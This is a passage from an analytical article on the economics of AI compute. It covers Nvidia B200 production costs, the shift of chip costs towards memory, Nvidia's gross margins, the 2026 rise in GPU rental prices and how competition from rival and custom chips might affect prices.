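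Packaging yield is the least certain input. Assuming a range of 65% to 95%, Epoch AI estimates the resulting loss at $420 to $1,700 per chip. Varying memory prices across their full range changes the total cost by about $700, including the effect on failed packages, and varying die yields changes it by about as much. Blackwell's packaging yields were poor at first but recovered by late 2024 and continued to improve through 2025, though probably not to the 95–99% that TSMC achieves with the older process. At a 90% yield, the loss would be about $420 and a B200 would cost about $5,800 to make.

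The simulation cannot account for errors in its input ranges. If memory makers charged $25 per gigabyte, for example, the true cost would fall outside the published range.

Two outside checks support the estimate. An analyst at the investment bank Raymond James put the cost of making a B200 at about $6,000 in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says Blackwell GPU to cost $30,000*. The second check uses Nvidia's accounts, which show that it wrote off $1.9 billion of inventory after new US export rules in April 2025 left it with unsold H20 chips, the weakened model for China. Companies record inventory at cost, so dividing the write-off by the modelled cost of an H20 should give the number of chips. Epoch AI gets 600,000 to 700,000, which matches independent reports. This check tests the cost model on an older and simpler chip, so it is weak evidence about Blackwell's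 packaging yield.

### How the shares changed from 2024 to 2025

Logic accounts for little of the B200's cost, which is typical of AI chips. Epoch AI estimated the component costs of every AI chip designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, then multiplied them by the number of chips each company made.

| Component | First quarter of 2024 | Fourth quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 52% (48–56%; 42–62%) | 63% (60–67%; 54–73%) |
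| Logic dies | 14% (12–17%; 10–20%) | 13% (10–16%; 9–19%) |
| Packaging | 19% (14–24%; 12–27%) | 15% (11–19%; 9–22%) |
| Auxiliary parts | 15% (13–18%; 11–21%) | 10% (8–10%; 7–12%) |

*Shares of component spending by the four designers. The first range varies only that component's cost. The second also moves all the other costs to the opposite extreme.*

The rise in memory's share is fairly certain because its narrower ranges for the two quarters do not overlap. The wider ranges do overlap, but memory's share could have stayed flat only if the model overestimated memory costs in one quarter and underestimated them in the other. That is unlikely because the estimates for both quarters rely on similar sources. The fall in packaging's share is less certain because even its narrower ranges overlap.

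The four companies' spending on packaging rose from $4.0 billion in 2024 to $8.3 billion in 2025, but their spending on memory grew faster, from $12.1 billion to $31.5 billion. Spending on logic dies rose from $3.1 billion to $7.0 billion. Total component spending grew from $22 billion to $52 billion, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) attributes about $20 billion of the increase to memory.

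The main reason is that newer chips carry more memory. The H100 has 80 GB, its successor the H200 has 141 GB, and the B300, a later version of Blackwell, has 288 GB. The B300 is otherwise much like the B200, so the B200 calculation can be repeated with 288 GB of memory at $15 per gigabyte and packaging that costs 25–40% more. The result is about $8,600 for a B300, of which memory makes up 64% and logic 13%. These are almost exactly the shares for all four designers at the end of 2025, when the B300 was Nvidia's best-selling chip.

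### The H100 and Rubin

The Raymond James analyst put the cost of an H100 at about $3,100, roughly half that of a B200. An H100 has one logic die, and a B200 has two. Epoch AI counts a B200 as equal to about 2.5 H100s in computing power, so by the analyst's figures, a dollar of production cost bought about 30% more computing power with the B200.

The gain in operations per dollar of production cost from the H100 to the B200 may be even smaller. Epoch AI estimates that an H200 costs $3,480 to make. It has the same logic die as an H100 but 61 GB more memory, which costs about $900 at $15 per gigabyte. This would put an H100 at about $2,600, in which case operations per dollar hardly improved.

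The two chips went on sale a little over two years apart, so a 30% gain corresponds to a doubling time of about six years, compared with 1.7 years for what buyers got per dollar. One pair of chips is weak evidence for a trend, and early packaging failures raised the cost of the B200. But the result makes sense because Nvidia built the B200 by joining two dies of about the H100's size, made with a similar process, and adding 2.4 times as much memory. Nvidia's cost per operation therefore fell only slightly, and part of the improvement buyers saw must have come from Nvidia charging a smaller multiple of its costs.

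Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, probably continues the shift towards memory. A Rubin chip has 288 GB of HBM4, a newer and more expensive type, and three estimates of its cost agree fairly well:

- The bank BofA's price of $18.40 per gigabyte, reported in *ИИ-стойка Nvidia Rubin Ultra будет стоить около 21 млн долларов* (2026), implies about $5,300 per chip.
- Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Pushes Memory Costs Higher* gives $4,943.
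- TrendForce, a market research firm, reports an expected price of more than $600 for each stack. With eight stacks, that is at least $4,800.

The logic dies move to TSMC's 3-nanometre process, where a wafer costs about $20,000. If the dies are similar to the B200's in size and yield, the pair will cost a little over $1,000, about a fifth as much as the memory.

Estimates for complete Rubin modules are less reliable. Digital Citizen reports a total of $38,902 for a "Superchip", which combines two Rubin chips with an ordinary processor, but that total appears to include HBM for only one of the two Rubin chips. Other widely quoted figures, such as Morgan Stanley's $7.8 million for a rack of 72 Rubin chips, are estimates of what cloud companies pay, not what Nvidia spends, as PC Gamer points out.

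Because of the memory shortage, analysts expect HBM contract prices to rise by more than half in 2027 (TrendForce, 2026). The memory in one Rubin chip would then cost about $7,500, more than an entire B200 costs to make. To save money on memory, Nvidia reportedly plans to use stacks of eight memory layers instead of twelve in the next version of Rubin, according to *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (Wang, 2026). If the capacity of each layer stayed the same, each stack would hold a third less.

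### Fixed costs of design

The $6,400 leaves out development costs, which, unlike the costs above, don't recur with every chip. According to *How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from the AI policy think tank IAPS, designing a leading AI chip takes a year or longer, and companies such as Nvidia and AMD have tens of thousands of employees. The foundry also needs a set of masks, the patterned plates it uses to print the circuits, and correcting a mistake can require new ones. Fixing Blackwell's early yield problems required a mask change. Development costs also include the software that developers need to run their models on the chip.

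Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said developing the Blackwell generation cost more than $10 billion, Tom's Hardware reported in 2024. The development cost per chip depends on how many Nvidia sells. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia had sold about 2.5 million B200s and B300s by late October 2025, so the development cost was about $3,900 per chip. It would fall to $2,000 at 5 million chips and $1,000 at 10 million.

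Companies that sell fewer chips are at a disadvantage because design adds more to the cost of each one. Live in the Future assumes that a company can design its own chip for $500 million, a twentieth of what Nvidia spent. Design then adds $500 to the cost of each chip if the company makes a million of them, but $5,000 if it makes only 100,000, which is nearly as much as it costs to produce a B200.

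Design costs are also large enough that cutting them would matter. If AI tools had halved the cost of developing Blackwell, Nvidia would have saved $1,000 per chip over 5 million chips, almost as much as it paid TSMC for each chip's logic dies.

### What cheaper silicon could save

| Change | Saving per B200 | Share of production cost |
|---|---|---|
| Every logic die works | $450 | 7% |
| Wafers cost half as much | $570 | 9% |
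| Logic dies are free | $1,140 | 18% |
| Every package works | $1,000 | 16% |
| Memory costs half as much | $1,840 | 29% |

*Savings include the effect on failed packages.*

Cheaper logic silicon can therefore remove only a small part of the production cost. A perfect die yield would save 7%. Even if the logic dies were free, the same production budget would make only 22% more chips, which is less than a third of a doubling, or about six months of progress at the current rate. If AI raises a foundry's yield, or a new foundry sells wafers at a discount, the cost of a finished chip should fall only modestly. Better packaging yields or cheaper memory would reduce it more.

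A better circuit design could save more than cheaper silicon. If it let the same two dies do 22% more operations, the cost per operation would fall by 18%, as much as if the dies were free. But a faster chip usually needs more memory to keep it supplied with data. From the H100 to the B200, memory grew almost exactly in proportion to speed. If Nvidia had to add 22% more memory to match the faster dies, the saving would shrink from 18% to about 8%.

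## What buyers pay for chips, systems and rented compute

A B200 sells for at least four and a half times what it costs to make. gentic.news' *Nvidia B200 Costs $6,400 to Produce, Gross Margin Hits 82%* (2026) gives a price of $30,000 to $40,000, against the $6,400 production cost that Epoch AI estimates. The gross margin is therefore 79% to 84%. Nvidia's accounts show a lower margin, about 75%, for the whole company.

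Most of the gap probably comes from the ordinary processors and network equipment that Nvidia sells with its chips, which Epoch AI's estimate leaves out. If the chip modules earned a margin of 80% and the other hardware earned 60%, the other hardware would need to make up about a fifth of data centre revenue to bring the overall data centre margin down to 76%.

Gaming chips explain little of the gap. Their margin was about 58% in the quarter to July 2026, according to S&P Global (2026), but Nvidia earned only $7.2 billion of its $96.2 billion in revenue outside data centres. Excluding all of those sales would raise the company's margin by just over one percentage point.

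Nvidia's accounts also include losses that an estimate for one working chip leaves out. Unsold H20 chips and supply contracts that Nvidia could no longer use led to a $4.5 billion charge. This cut the gross margin for the quarter to April 2025 from about 71% to about 60%, based on figures from NVIDIA (2026).

### Nvidia's margins in 2026

| Period | Gross margin |
|---|---|
| Quarter to January 2026 | 75% |
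| Quarter to April 2026 | 74.9% |
| Quarter to July 2026 | 75.0% |
| Quarter to October 2026 | 74.8% |
| Quarter to January 2027 (company forecast) | 71–72% |
| Year to January 2028 (company forecast) | 72–73% |

On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, chief financial officer Colette Kress blamed the expected fall in margin on memory prices, which had risen more than the company had predicted and were still rising. She said the margin would recover slightly once price increases took effect in the quarter that starts on February 1, 2027. When the margin slipped to 74.8% in November, Nvidia attributed the change to the early stages of the Rubin rollout, according to the Observer. The two explanations are compatible because Rubin uses a newer and more expensive type of memory.

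This fall in margin will not make compute cheaper. If the margin drops from 74.8% to 71.5%, Nvidia's costs rise from 25.2 to 28.5 cents per dollar of revenue, or by about 13%, and much of the increase goes to memory makers. Buyers may even pay more. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q2 FY 2027* says some customers have been told of price rises of more than 15% on AI servers. A 15% rise would cancel about a fifth of a doubling in FLOP per dollar, or four months of progress at the current rate. Nvidia's lower margin in early 2027 is therefore a result of higher costs rather than a sign of stronger competition.

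Nvidia still has a lot of room to cut prices. For the quarter to October, it reported an operating profit of 67% of revenue. Research and other overheads took about 8%, down from 11% in the previous fiscal year. Nvidia has also begun to take a share of the rental income of some cloud companies whose data centres it helps to finance, so it can earn more from a chip than its selling price.

### What else a training cluster costs

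Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. Spreading the up-front cost over the life of the equipment and buildings gives the annual total of about $8.5 billion mentioned earlier, which divides roughly as follows.

| Cost | Share of annual cost |
|---|---|
| Servers, including the AI chips | 60% |
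| Network, buildings and electrical equipment | 29% |
| Electricity | 7% |
| Other running costs | 4% |

Electricity could cost more than this. The Bernstein analyst Rasgon, as reported in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, puts it at $1.3 billion a year for each gigawatt, but assumes a price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, nearly twice Epoch AI's. Even then, power would make up only about 14% of the total. Rasgon considers the cost of staff at the site negligible. (The researchers who develop the AI model are expensive, but their salaries are not part of the price of compute.)

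Chips make up most of the cost of the servers. Wing VC's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* estimates that a rack of 72 Nvidia chips costs about $5.7 million once it is installed in a working data centre. The chip modules account for about $3.4 million of that, or 60% of the up-front cost. Cottier and colleagues put the share at 44% for training runs up to 2023. The two figures don't cover quite the same costs, so they are only weak evidence that the share has grown, but half is a reasonable round number for the chips' share.

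Suppose, then, that chips are half of the total cost and their price halves. The total falls by a quarter, so a dollar buys 1 / 0.75, or 1.33, times as much compute. That is about 0.4 of a doubling, or eight to nine months of progress at the current rate. More generally,

doublings gained = −log₂(1 − chips' share of total cost × fraction cut from their price)

With chips at 60% of the cost, halving their price gives 0.51 of a doubling.

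Further cuts in chip prices help less and less, because chips become a smaller part of the total cost. After the first halving in the example, they make up a third of it. A second halving adds 0.26 of a doubling, and a third adds 0.15. Free chips would give one doubling in all.

Competition could do somewhat better than this if it also lowered the price of the other equipment Nvidia sells. Nvidia told investors that its potential revenue from a gigawatt of data centre had grown from $18 billion with Hopper, the H100's generation, to $25 billion with Blackwell and $40 billion with Rubin. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, put the full cost of a gigawatt at about $60 billion. These are round numbers from a seller, and the $40 billion includes ordinary processors, network equipment and extra chips for running finished models. But if Nvidia does receive two-thirds of the total, halving all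 its prices would cut the cost of building a data centre by a third. A dollar of construction spending would then buy 1.5 times as much, which is nearly 0.6 of a doubling.

### The rise in rents

Higher rental prices in 2026 affected developers who rent chips very differently from those who already owned them. The price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 cloud companies, buyers and sellers each month and checks their answers against actual transactions.

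The longer price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows how unusual this was.

| Period | One-year H100 contract, per hour | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | $3.05 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $2.20–2.50 | $2.35 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $2.00 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $1.70 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.35 |
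| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | $2.40 |

*Ranges run from the 25th to the 75th percentile of prices.*

Rents rose in five months back to their level of nearly two years earlier. A renter who reached 40% of the H100's peak speed got about 8.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in October 2025 and 6.1 × 10¹⁷ in March 2026, a loss of almost half a doubling.

Published prices barely showed this increase. SemiAnalysis also has an index that combines advertised prices with contract surveys, and it fell from $2.84 in October to $2.80 in March. Cloud companies that rent chips by the hour seldom change their advertised rates, so in a shortage, chips run out before those rates rise. H100s available without a contract had sold out by February.

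Rents kept rising. In March, SemiAnalysis found that some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the same rate they had agreed to two or three years earlier. By November, according to Kress, some customers were paying up to twice their original rate to renew multiyear rentals of Hopper chips, and rents for the B300 had risen more than 60% since its introduction. Kress has an interest in showing investors that Nvidia's chips hold their value, and "up to twice" describes only the largest increases. But SemiAnalysis's surveys also show rents rising.

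Rents for Hopper chips rose, although before late 2025 most people in the industry had expected them to fall as Blackwell arrived with much cheaper compute. SemiAnalysis gives several reasons for the rise. Demand for running AI models grew very quickly, especially for agents that work through long tasks. AI labs renewed their contracts on old clusters, which kept those chips off the market. When memory became expensive, server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen. Some cloud companies then delayed or cancelled new clusters, which reduced the supply of chips for rent and pushed rents up further.

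The largest developers usually sign four- or five-year contracts for very large clusters, at private prices. They don't pay the one-year price for most of their compute. SemiAnalysis considers the one-year contract the most sensitive sign of a shortage because it reflects demand from smaller customers and from large ones that have run out of capacity elsewhere.

### Why old chips can cost more while new ones improve

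New chips kept getting better value. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar* compares the cost of running Kimi, a large Chinese language model, on different chips. At a moderate response speed, a GB300 system produced about twice as much text per dollar as a B200. But the advantage of newer systems depends on the task. At a much higher speed, the GB200, an earlier Blackwell system, produced only 9% more text per dollar than the B200. Both results are for running a finished model, and the gain for training might differ.

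Better chips can only bring down the rent of older ones if there are enough of them. A customer who can choose freely between two chips will pay no more per operation for the old one than for the new one:

highest rent for old chip = rent for new chip × (speed of old chip / speed of new chip)

A B200 does the work of about 2.5 H100s. In July 2026 it cost a large cloud company about $1.73 an hour to own and run, according to SemiAnalysis. If every customer could rent a B200 at that cost, nobody would pay more than $1.73 / 2.5, or about $0.70, an hour for an H100. The actual H100 rental price in April was about $2.40 an hour. Part of the difference is the cloud company's normal profit and the higher borrowing costs of smaller firms, but most of it probably reflects the shortage. Customers who could not get a B200 bid against each other for the remaining H100s. At the April H100 price, a B200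 could rent for up to 2.5 × $2.40, or $6, an hour.

So production cost and rent can move in opposite directions. The cost of a new chip's operations depends on technology and suppliers' margins. When supply is short, rent depends on what the last customer to get a chip is willing to pay. A cut in Nvidia's prices would not by itself lower rents then, because cloud companies would keep the difference. Their customers would benefit only if the cut led to more chips.

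Higher rental prices also affect developers who own their chips. A developer who bought H100s in 2024 pays nothing extra to train on them, but gives up more rental income by doing so. The chips also keep their value longer, which contradicts Cottier and colleagues' assumption that hardware loses value as fast as newer hardware improves.

The price of using finished AI models is a poor guide to the price of chips, systems or rented compute. Kress said prices for tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies charge for, had fallen nearly 60% between May and November, while chip rents rose. Better software, smaller models and faster chips can produce more tokens per hour of compute, so the price per token can fall even when an hour of compute becomes more expensive.

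### Patel's argument that compute will get much more expensive

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks the rise in rents could be just the beginning. Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year, while the compute available to a leading lab has grown about threefold. If both trends continue, each unit of compute has to bring in 3.3 times as much revenue a year from now. Patel sees three ways for this to happen:

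- Labs could use more of their compute to serve customers and less to train new models.
- They could charge customers more relative to what the compute costs them.
- The compute itself could become more expensive.

Labs want to avoid the first because training produces their next models. The second has limits, since Patel thinks Anthropic's margin on its best model is probably already above 80%. An 80% margin would have to rise to 94% to account for the whole 3.3-fold increase, which Patel finds implausible. That leaves a large rise in the price of compute.

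Patel estimates how high the rental price could go by comparing compute with human labour. If a single H100 could run an AI as good as a human software engineer, it could do work worth over $250,000 a year, or about $28 an hour, which Patel puts at 15 times the current rent. Patel thinks that adding millions of AI engineers might not lower the value of each one's work in the long run, since economists generally find that skilled immigration does not lower wages in the long run.

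At such prices, many current uses of AI, such as generating short videos, would no longer be worth the cost. Customers would also pay more for the best model, since a weaker one would waste expensive compute. New developers without revenue would struggle to afford training.

The argument relies heavily on tenfold revenue growth, which Patel assumes rather than predicts. If revenue grew fivefold instead, each unit of compute would need to bring in only 1.7 times as much. A rise in the margin from 80% to 88% would be enough, with no increase in the price of compute. The $28 figure is the most an employer would pay for an hour of such work, but competition between chip owners would push the rent down towards the cost of providing the chip.

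One reader objected that much valuable work depends on the physical world. An AI might design a drug in hours, for example, but the trials would still take years, so faster thinking would earn less there than in programming. Another pointed out that Chinese companies offer similar models for a fraction of the price. That is a good reason to doubt that labs' margins can keep rising, but weak evidence that compute will get cheaper, because those models need chips too. SemiAnalysis lists the popularity of freely available models among the causes of the shortage.

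Patel's view of supply is easier to defend. The threefold annual growth in compute comes from better chips (1.4-fold), new factories (1.2-fold) and a shift of the most advanced wafers from phones and other products to AI chips (1.8-fold). That shift has to stop when there are few wafers left to move, and Patel expects AI's share of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers to rise from 60% to 86% by the end of 2027. If nothing replaced it, growth would slow to about 1.7-fold a year.

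### How new supply could bring rents down

After an earlier shortage, the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract fell 44% between early 2023 and October 2025, as cloud companies bought more chips and competed for customers.

Current rents also give investors a strong reason to build. Patel notes that Google reportedly pays SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 Blackwell chips, which is about $11 an hour or roughly $98,000 a year for each chip. Wing VC puts the cost of an installed rack at $5.7 million, or $79,000 per chip, so a chip rented at that rate would earn back its cost in about ten months, before running costs. Huang said in August that he had heard of investments in compute paying for themselves in less than a year.

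Much of the new supply is already on order. Nvidia's commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $390 billion in October, including $203 billion for the fiscal year to January 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Nvidia expects the specialist cloud companies that rent out its chips to have 8 gigawatts of capacity installed by the end of the year, up from about 3 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

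But demand may grow just as fast. Nvidia expects its revenue to rise about 75% in fiscal 2028, according to NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'*, and part of that will come from higher prices, not more chips. In August, when the forecast was 70%, customers' plans pointed to growth of 100%, and Kress expected supply to remain short at least until the end of that fiscal year. Nvidia benefits when customers believe they should order early, but its purchase commitments suggest it believes this too. In March, SemiAnalysis also thought rents were more likely to rise than fall, and said the arrival of GB300 clusters would be one of the main tests.

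Patel accepts that compute will eventually become cheap again. He mentions the biologist Paul Ehrlich's 1980 bet with the economist Julian Simon that a group of metals would become more expensive over the next decade. Ehrlich lost, because high prices led people to find more metal and better ways to use it. Patel thinks the compute market will respond to high prices more slowly, since chip factories take longer to expand than mines and nothing else can do a chip's job. The evidence so far supports a shortage lasting into 2028 much better than it supports a fifteenfold rise in rents.

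Even a temporary shortage can badly distort the measured doubling time. Suppose the cost of owning compute keeps halving every 1.7 years, but a shortage doubles rents relative to that cost over two years. Renters would gain 1.2 doublings from better chips and lose one to higher rents, so the measured doubling time of their FLOP per dollar would be about 11 years. If the shortage disappeared over the next two years, the measured doubling time would drop to 11 months, even though the technology had improved at the same rate throughout. A fifteenfold rise in rents relative to the cost of owning would cancel 3.9 doublings, or more than six years of hardware progress.

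## More chip designers and the effect of competition

Nvidia's gross margin of about 75% leaves rivals plenty of room to undercut its prices. The first strong rival would lower chip prices the most, and each later one would lower them less. None of them would lower prices much while they all depend on the same scarce factories.

### How the price depends on the number of sellers

Suppose n companies sell identical chips that cost c each to make. Each company decides how many chips to produce, and the price P falls as the total number on the market rises. A company that already sells q chips gains P − c by making one more, but the extra chip slightly lowers the price of all its others. The company stops adding chips when the gain equals the loss:

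P − c = q × (fall in price from one more chip)

Dividing both sides by P gives the company's gross margin:

gross margin = (P − c) / P = market share / elasticity

The elasticity is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. With n equal sellers, each has a market share of 1/n, so

gross margin = 1 / (n × elasticity)

Economists call this the Cournot model. A single seller that earns a 75% margin must face a demand elasticity of 1 / 0.75, or 1.33. If the elasticity stays at 1.33, adding sellers changes the price as follows.

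| Equal sellers | Gross margin | Price / cost | Doublings gained, chip only | Doublings gained, whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 4.00 | – | – |
| 2 | 38% | 1.60 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 25% | 1.33 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 19% | 1.23 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 8% | 1.08 | 1.9 | 0.7 |

*Doublings of FLOP per dollar compared with a single seller. The last column assumes that chips start as half the cost of the system.*

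A second seller lowers the chip price from 4 to 1.6 times cost, which adds 1.3 doublings of chip performance per dollar. Going from two sellers to four adds only about 0.4 doublings. For the whole system, the second seller is equivalent to ten or eleven months of progress at the current rate, and the third and fourth together are equivalent to about two months.

Nvidia already has some rivals, so these figures slightly overstate the gain from competition. It receives about 80% of spending on AI chips, and a 75% margin at that market share implies an elasticity of 0.8 / 0.75, or 1.07. Two equal sellers would then charge 1.9 times cost, a gain of 1.1 doublings from today's price.

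The model makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the chips are perfect substitutes and cost every company the same to make, that the companies do not collude, and that the elasticity stays constant as the price falls. It also assumes that the companies compete by choosing how much to produce. If they set prices instead, and each could supply the whole market, two sellers of identical chips would be enough to push the price down to cost. But real rivals sell different chips, which makes customers slower to switch and weakens the effect.

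The most important assumption at the moment is that the companies can produce more chips. At an elasticity of 1.33, the price falls from 4 to 1.6 times cost only if the two sellers together make 3.4 times as many chips as the single seller did. If foundries and memory makers can supply only 20% more, bidding among buyers will limit the price drop to about 13%, however many designers there are. Chips per dollar would then rise by 0.2 of a doubling instead of 1.3.

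If wafer and memory capacity cannot grow, a new designer can get supply only by outbidding another designer. Buyers as a group get no more chips, so they pay the same price. Nvidia's margin may still shrink, but the profit it loses goes to its suppliers, not its customers.

### Barriers to entry

Epoch AI notes that the performance a developer gets from a chip depends heavily on software, networking and memory, so a company entering this market needs more than a fast chip. If Nvidia's chip reaches 40% of its peak speed in training and a rival's reaches 25%, the rival has to charge 37.5% less per peak operation to match Nvidia's cost per operation performed. The developer also has to adapt its programs to the new chip before it can find out how fast they run.

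Nvidia increasingly sells whole systems, which makes it harder to challenge with a single product. Its Rubin system is a set of six chips that work together, and cloud companies can buy a single rack containing both the processors and the networking that connects them, according to the Observer.

The cost of design also limits how many sellers can survive. With four equal sellers, the table implies a price of about $7,900 for a chip that costs $6,400 to make. A designer that spent $10 billion on development, as Nvidia did on Blackwell, would have to sell nearly 7 million chips to recover that. With two sellers, it would have to sell 2.6 million. Companies that foresee this may never enter, so the market could settle at two or three large designers even without other barriers to entry.

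A rival with a good chip design still needs a manufacturer, and Nvidia has already reserved a great deal of manufacturing capacity through $390 billion of purchase commitments.

Nvidia also helps its customers pay. By late October 2026 it had guaranteed up to $118 billion of other companies' obligations, the Observer reports, including up to $105 billion for one campus in Ohio where OpenAI plans to lease space for Nvidia hardware. A customer that needs such help may find it hard to choose another supplier, because a rival would have to offer financing as well as a chip.

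Kshirsagar (2025), in *Lifespan of AI Chips*, argued that this kind of financing makes it harder for new companies to compete. Nvidia's investments and financing commitments then came to about 67% of its annual revenue, compared with 24% for Lucent, a telecoms equipment maker that lent heavily to its customers in the 1990s boom and later wrote off $3.5 billion of those loans. Kshirsagar worries mainly about competition between AI companies. The article's claim that AI chips last only one to three years looks doubtful now that customers are renewing rentals of three-year-old H100s at their original price or more, but the argument about financing does not depend on how long chips last. AMD reportedly used a similar arrangement to win OpenAI as a customer in 2025, so rivals with enough money can copy the tactic.

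Nvidia can also pay for a rival's technology. In March 2026 it announced a system based on designs it had licensed from Groq, a startup that makes chips for running finished models. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the deal was worth $17 billion.

### Buyers that design their own chips

Nvidia's largest customers are the companies best placed to get past these barriers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It also attributes to them about half of Nvidia's revenue from its main AI chips between 2023 and 2025. A company that already buys chips for its own use can design them without having to win over customers, and needs software only for its own programs.

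A company does not need many chips to recover the cost of designing its own. Suppose Nvidia sells a chip for $32,000 that costs $6,400 to make. If a company designs an equally good chip with the same manufacturing cost, and a partner such as Broadcom earns a 50% margin on it, the company pays $12,800 per chip and saves $19,200. It would recover a design budget of $500 million after about 26,000 chips, and even a budget of $10 billion after about 520,000.

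The chip may turn out late or slow, and the company would then have to buy from Nvidia anyway. But the large buyers are well above these numbers. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has ordered more than 3 million chips from Intel for 2028, The Standard reports. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with Broadcom covers custom chips for data centres that would draw 10 gigawatts, according to Kshirsagar.

A custom accelerator lowers its owner's compute costs even if Nvidia doesn't cut its prices. This matters for AI forecasts because Google trains its frontier models on its own chips. But if manufacturing capacity is fixed, each wafer used for Google's chips is unavailable for Nvidia's. A developer that has to buy from Nvidia then doesn't benefit from Google's savings, and may even pay more.

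### Performance per dollar, chip by chip

Epoch AI compares chips by their peak performance per dollar, adjusted for number format. On paper, the custom accelerators are far ahead.

| Chip | Performance per dollar, late 2025 | Price used |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.00 | What customers pay |
| Nvidia GB200 | 1.76 | What customers pay |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.33 | What customers pay |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 | What Amazon pays its partners |
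| Google TPU v6e | 5.88 | What Google pays its partners |

*Relative to an H100 at its 2025 price.*

Much of the difference comes from whose profit is included in the price, as shown in the last column. Nvidia's prices include its own profit, while the prices for Google's and Amazon's chips include a profit for the manufacturing partners but none for Google or Amazon. An outside buyer would have to pay more for those chips.

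The TPU v6e offers 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300, so the two would be equally good value if Google sold the TPU at a gross margin of 60%. Trainium2 would match the GB300 at a margin of 47%. Both margins are lower than Nvidia's, so Google and Amazon could undercut Nvidia and still earn a good profit, at least if customers could use their chips as efficiently as Nvidia's.

We can also compare the chips with everyone's profit removed. If Nvidia's margin on a GB300 is 80%, as Epoch AI estimates for the B200, the chip's performance per dollar of production cost is 2.33 / 0.2, or 11.7 on the same scale. If Google's partners have a 50% margin, the TPU v6e gets 5.88 / 0.5, or 11.8. Trainium2 gets 8.8. These margins are rough, so the near tie between Google and Nvidia is partly luck. But it suggests that Google's chips are cheap mainly because Google doesn't pay Nvidia's margin,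 not because their technology is much better.

A large move to custom accelerators would still raise average performance per dollar. If 25% of what buyers spent on Nvidia's chips in the last quarter of 2025 had gone to chips as cost-effective as the TPU v6e, the average would have been about a third higher, a one-off gain of 0.4 doublings.

### Rivals in 2026

By late 2025, rivals had not taken a noticeably larger share of spending on AI chips. Based on Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, Nvidia's main chips accounted for 81% of spending in the last quarter of 2024 and 80% a year later. These figures understate the share of custom accelerators, because Epoch AI counts them at cost. Measured by the performance of the chips sold, Nvidia's share was about 73%. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's share of all AI computing capacity at over 60%, with Google and Amazon accounting for much of the rest. According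 to Epoch AI, Google owned more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, largely because of its TPUs.

The most important change since then is that Google and Broadcom have begun selling TPUs directly to outside customers. Alphabet said these sales contributed to the 103% growth in Google Cloud's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and the investor Tomasz Tunguz told the Observer that the TPU business was "monstrous". But Google Cloud sells many other things, so its growth rate doesn't show how many TPUs it sold. Nvidia's data centre revenue grew by 110% over roughly the same period.

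Other companies are at an earlier stage. Meta planned to start manufacturing its own chip, Iris, in September as part of a four-generation project. Microsoft has also designed an AI processor. Anthropic confirmed in August that it wanted to start designing chips, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance*. OpenAI has a chip, but does not plan to sell it and did not design it for training. AMD sells chips to outside customers, including OpenAI. By contrast, SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, said in August that the company would use only Nvidia's hardware.

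Much of this competition is in inference, which means running a finished model. The Standard describes AMD and Intel as targeting that market, and custom chips can suit it better than Nvidia's. This competition helps training only indirectly. A company that serves its customers with its own chips can use more of its Nvidia chips for training, as long as making the new chips did not take manufacturing capacity away from Nvidia.

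So far there's no sign that rivals have reduced Nvidia's margin, which stayed close to 75% in the four quarters to October 2026. In August Nvidia forecast 74% for the last of those quarters and analysts expected 74.77%, but the actual margin was slightly higher than both. Analysts expected pressure on the margin from memory prices and the start of Rubin production, not from rivals. Nvidia tells investors that competing products have lowered its selling prices, but if so, the effect is too small to see in these figures.

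The markup model predicts this for a market short of capacity, so we can infer little from it about what rivals could do once supply meets demand. Nvidia might also have raised its prices further during the shortage if its biggest customers had lacked an alternative.

### How AMD's challenge affected Intel's prices

Intel dominated the market for personal computer processors in the 1990s much as Nvidia dominates AI chips today, and AMD was Intel's main rival.

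Aizcorbe (2005), in *Why Are Semiconductor Price Indexes Falling So Fast?*, measured how much of the fall in Intel's prices came from thinner margins, using quarterly estimates of each Intel processor's price, cost and sales from 1993 to 1999. An index that follows the price of the same chips from one quarter to the next fell by 24% a quarter. The average price of the chips Intel sold fell by only about 2% a quarter, because Intel kept replacing old chips with better ones at similar prices. Aizcorbe counts the 22-point difference as improvement in quality. Intel's shrinking markup lowered the average price by about 6 points a quarter, but the rising cost of a chip offset part of this, leaving the 2-point fall.

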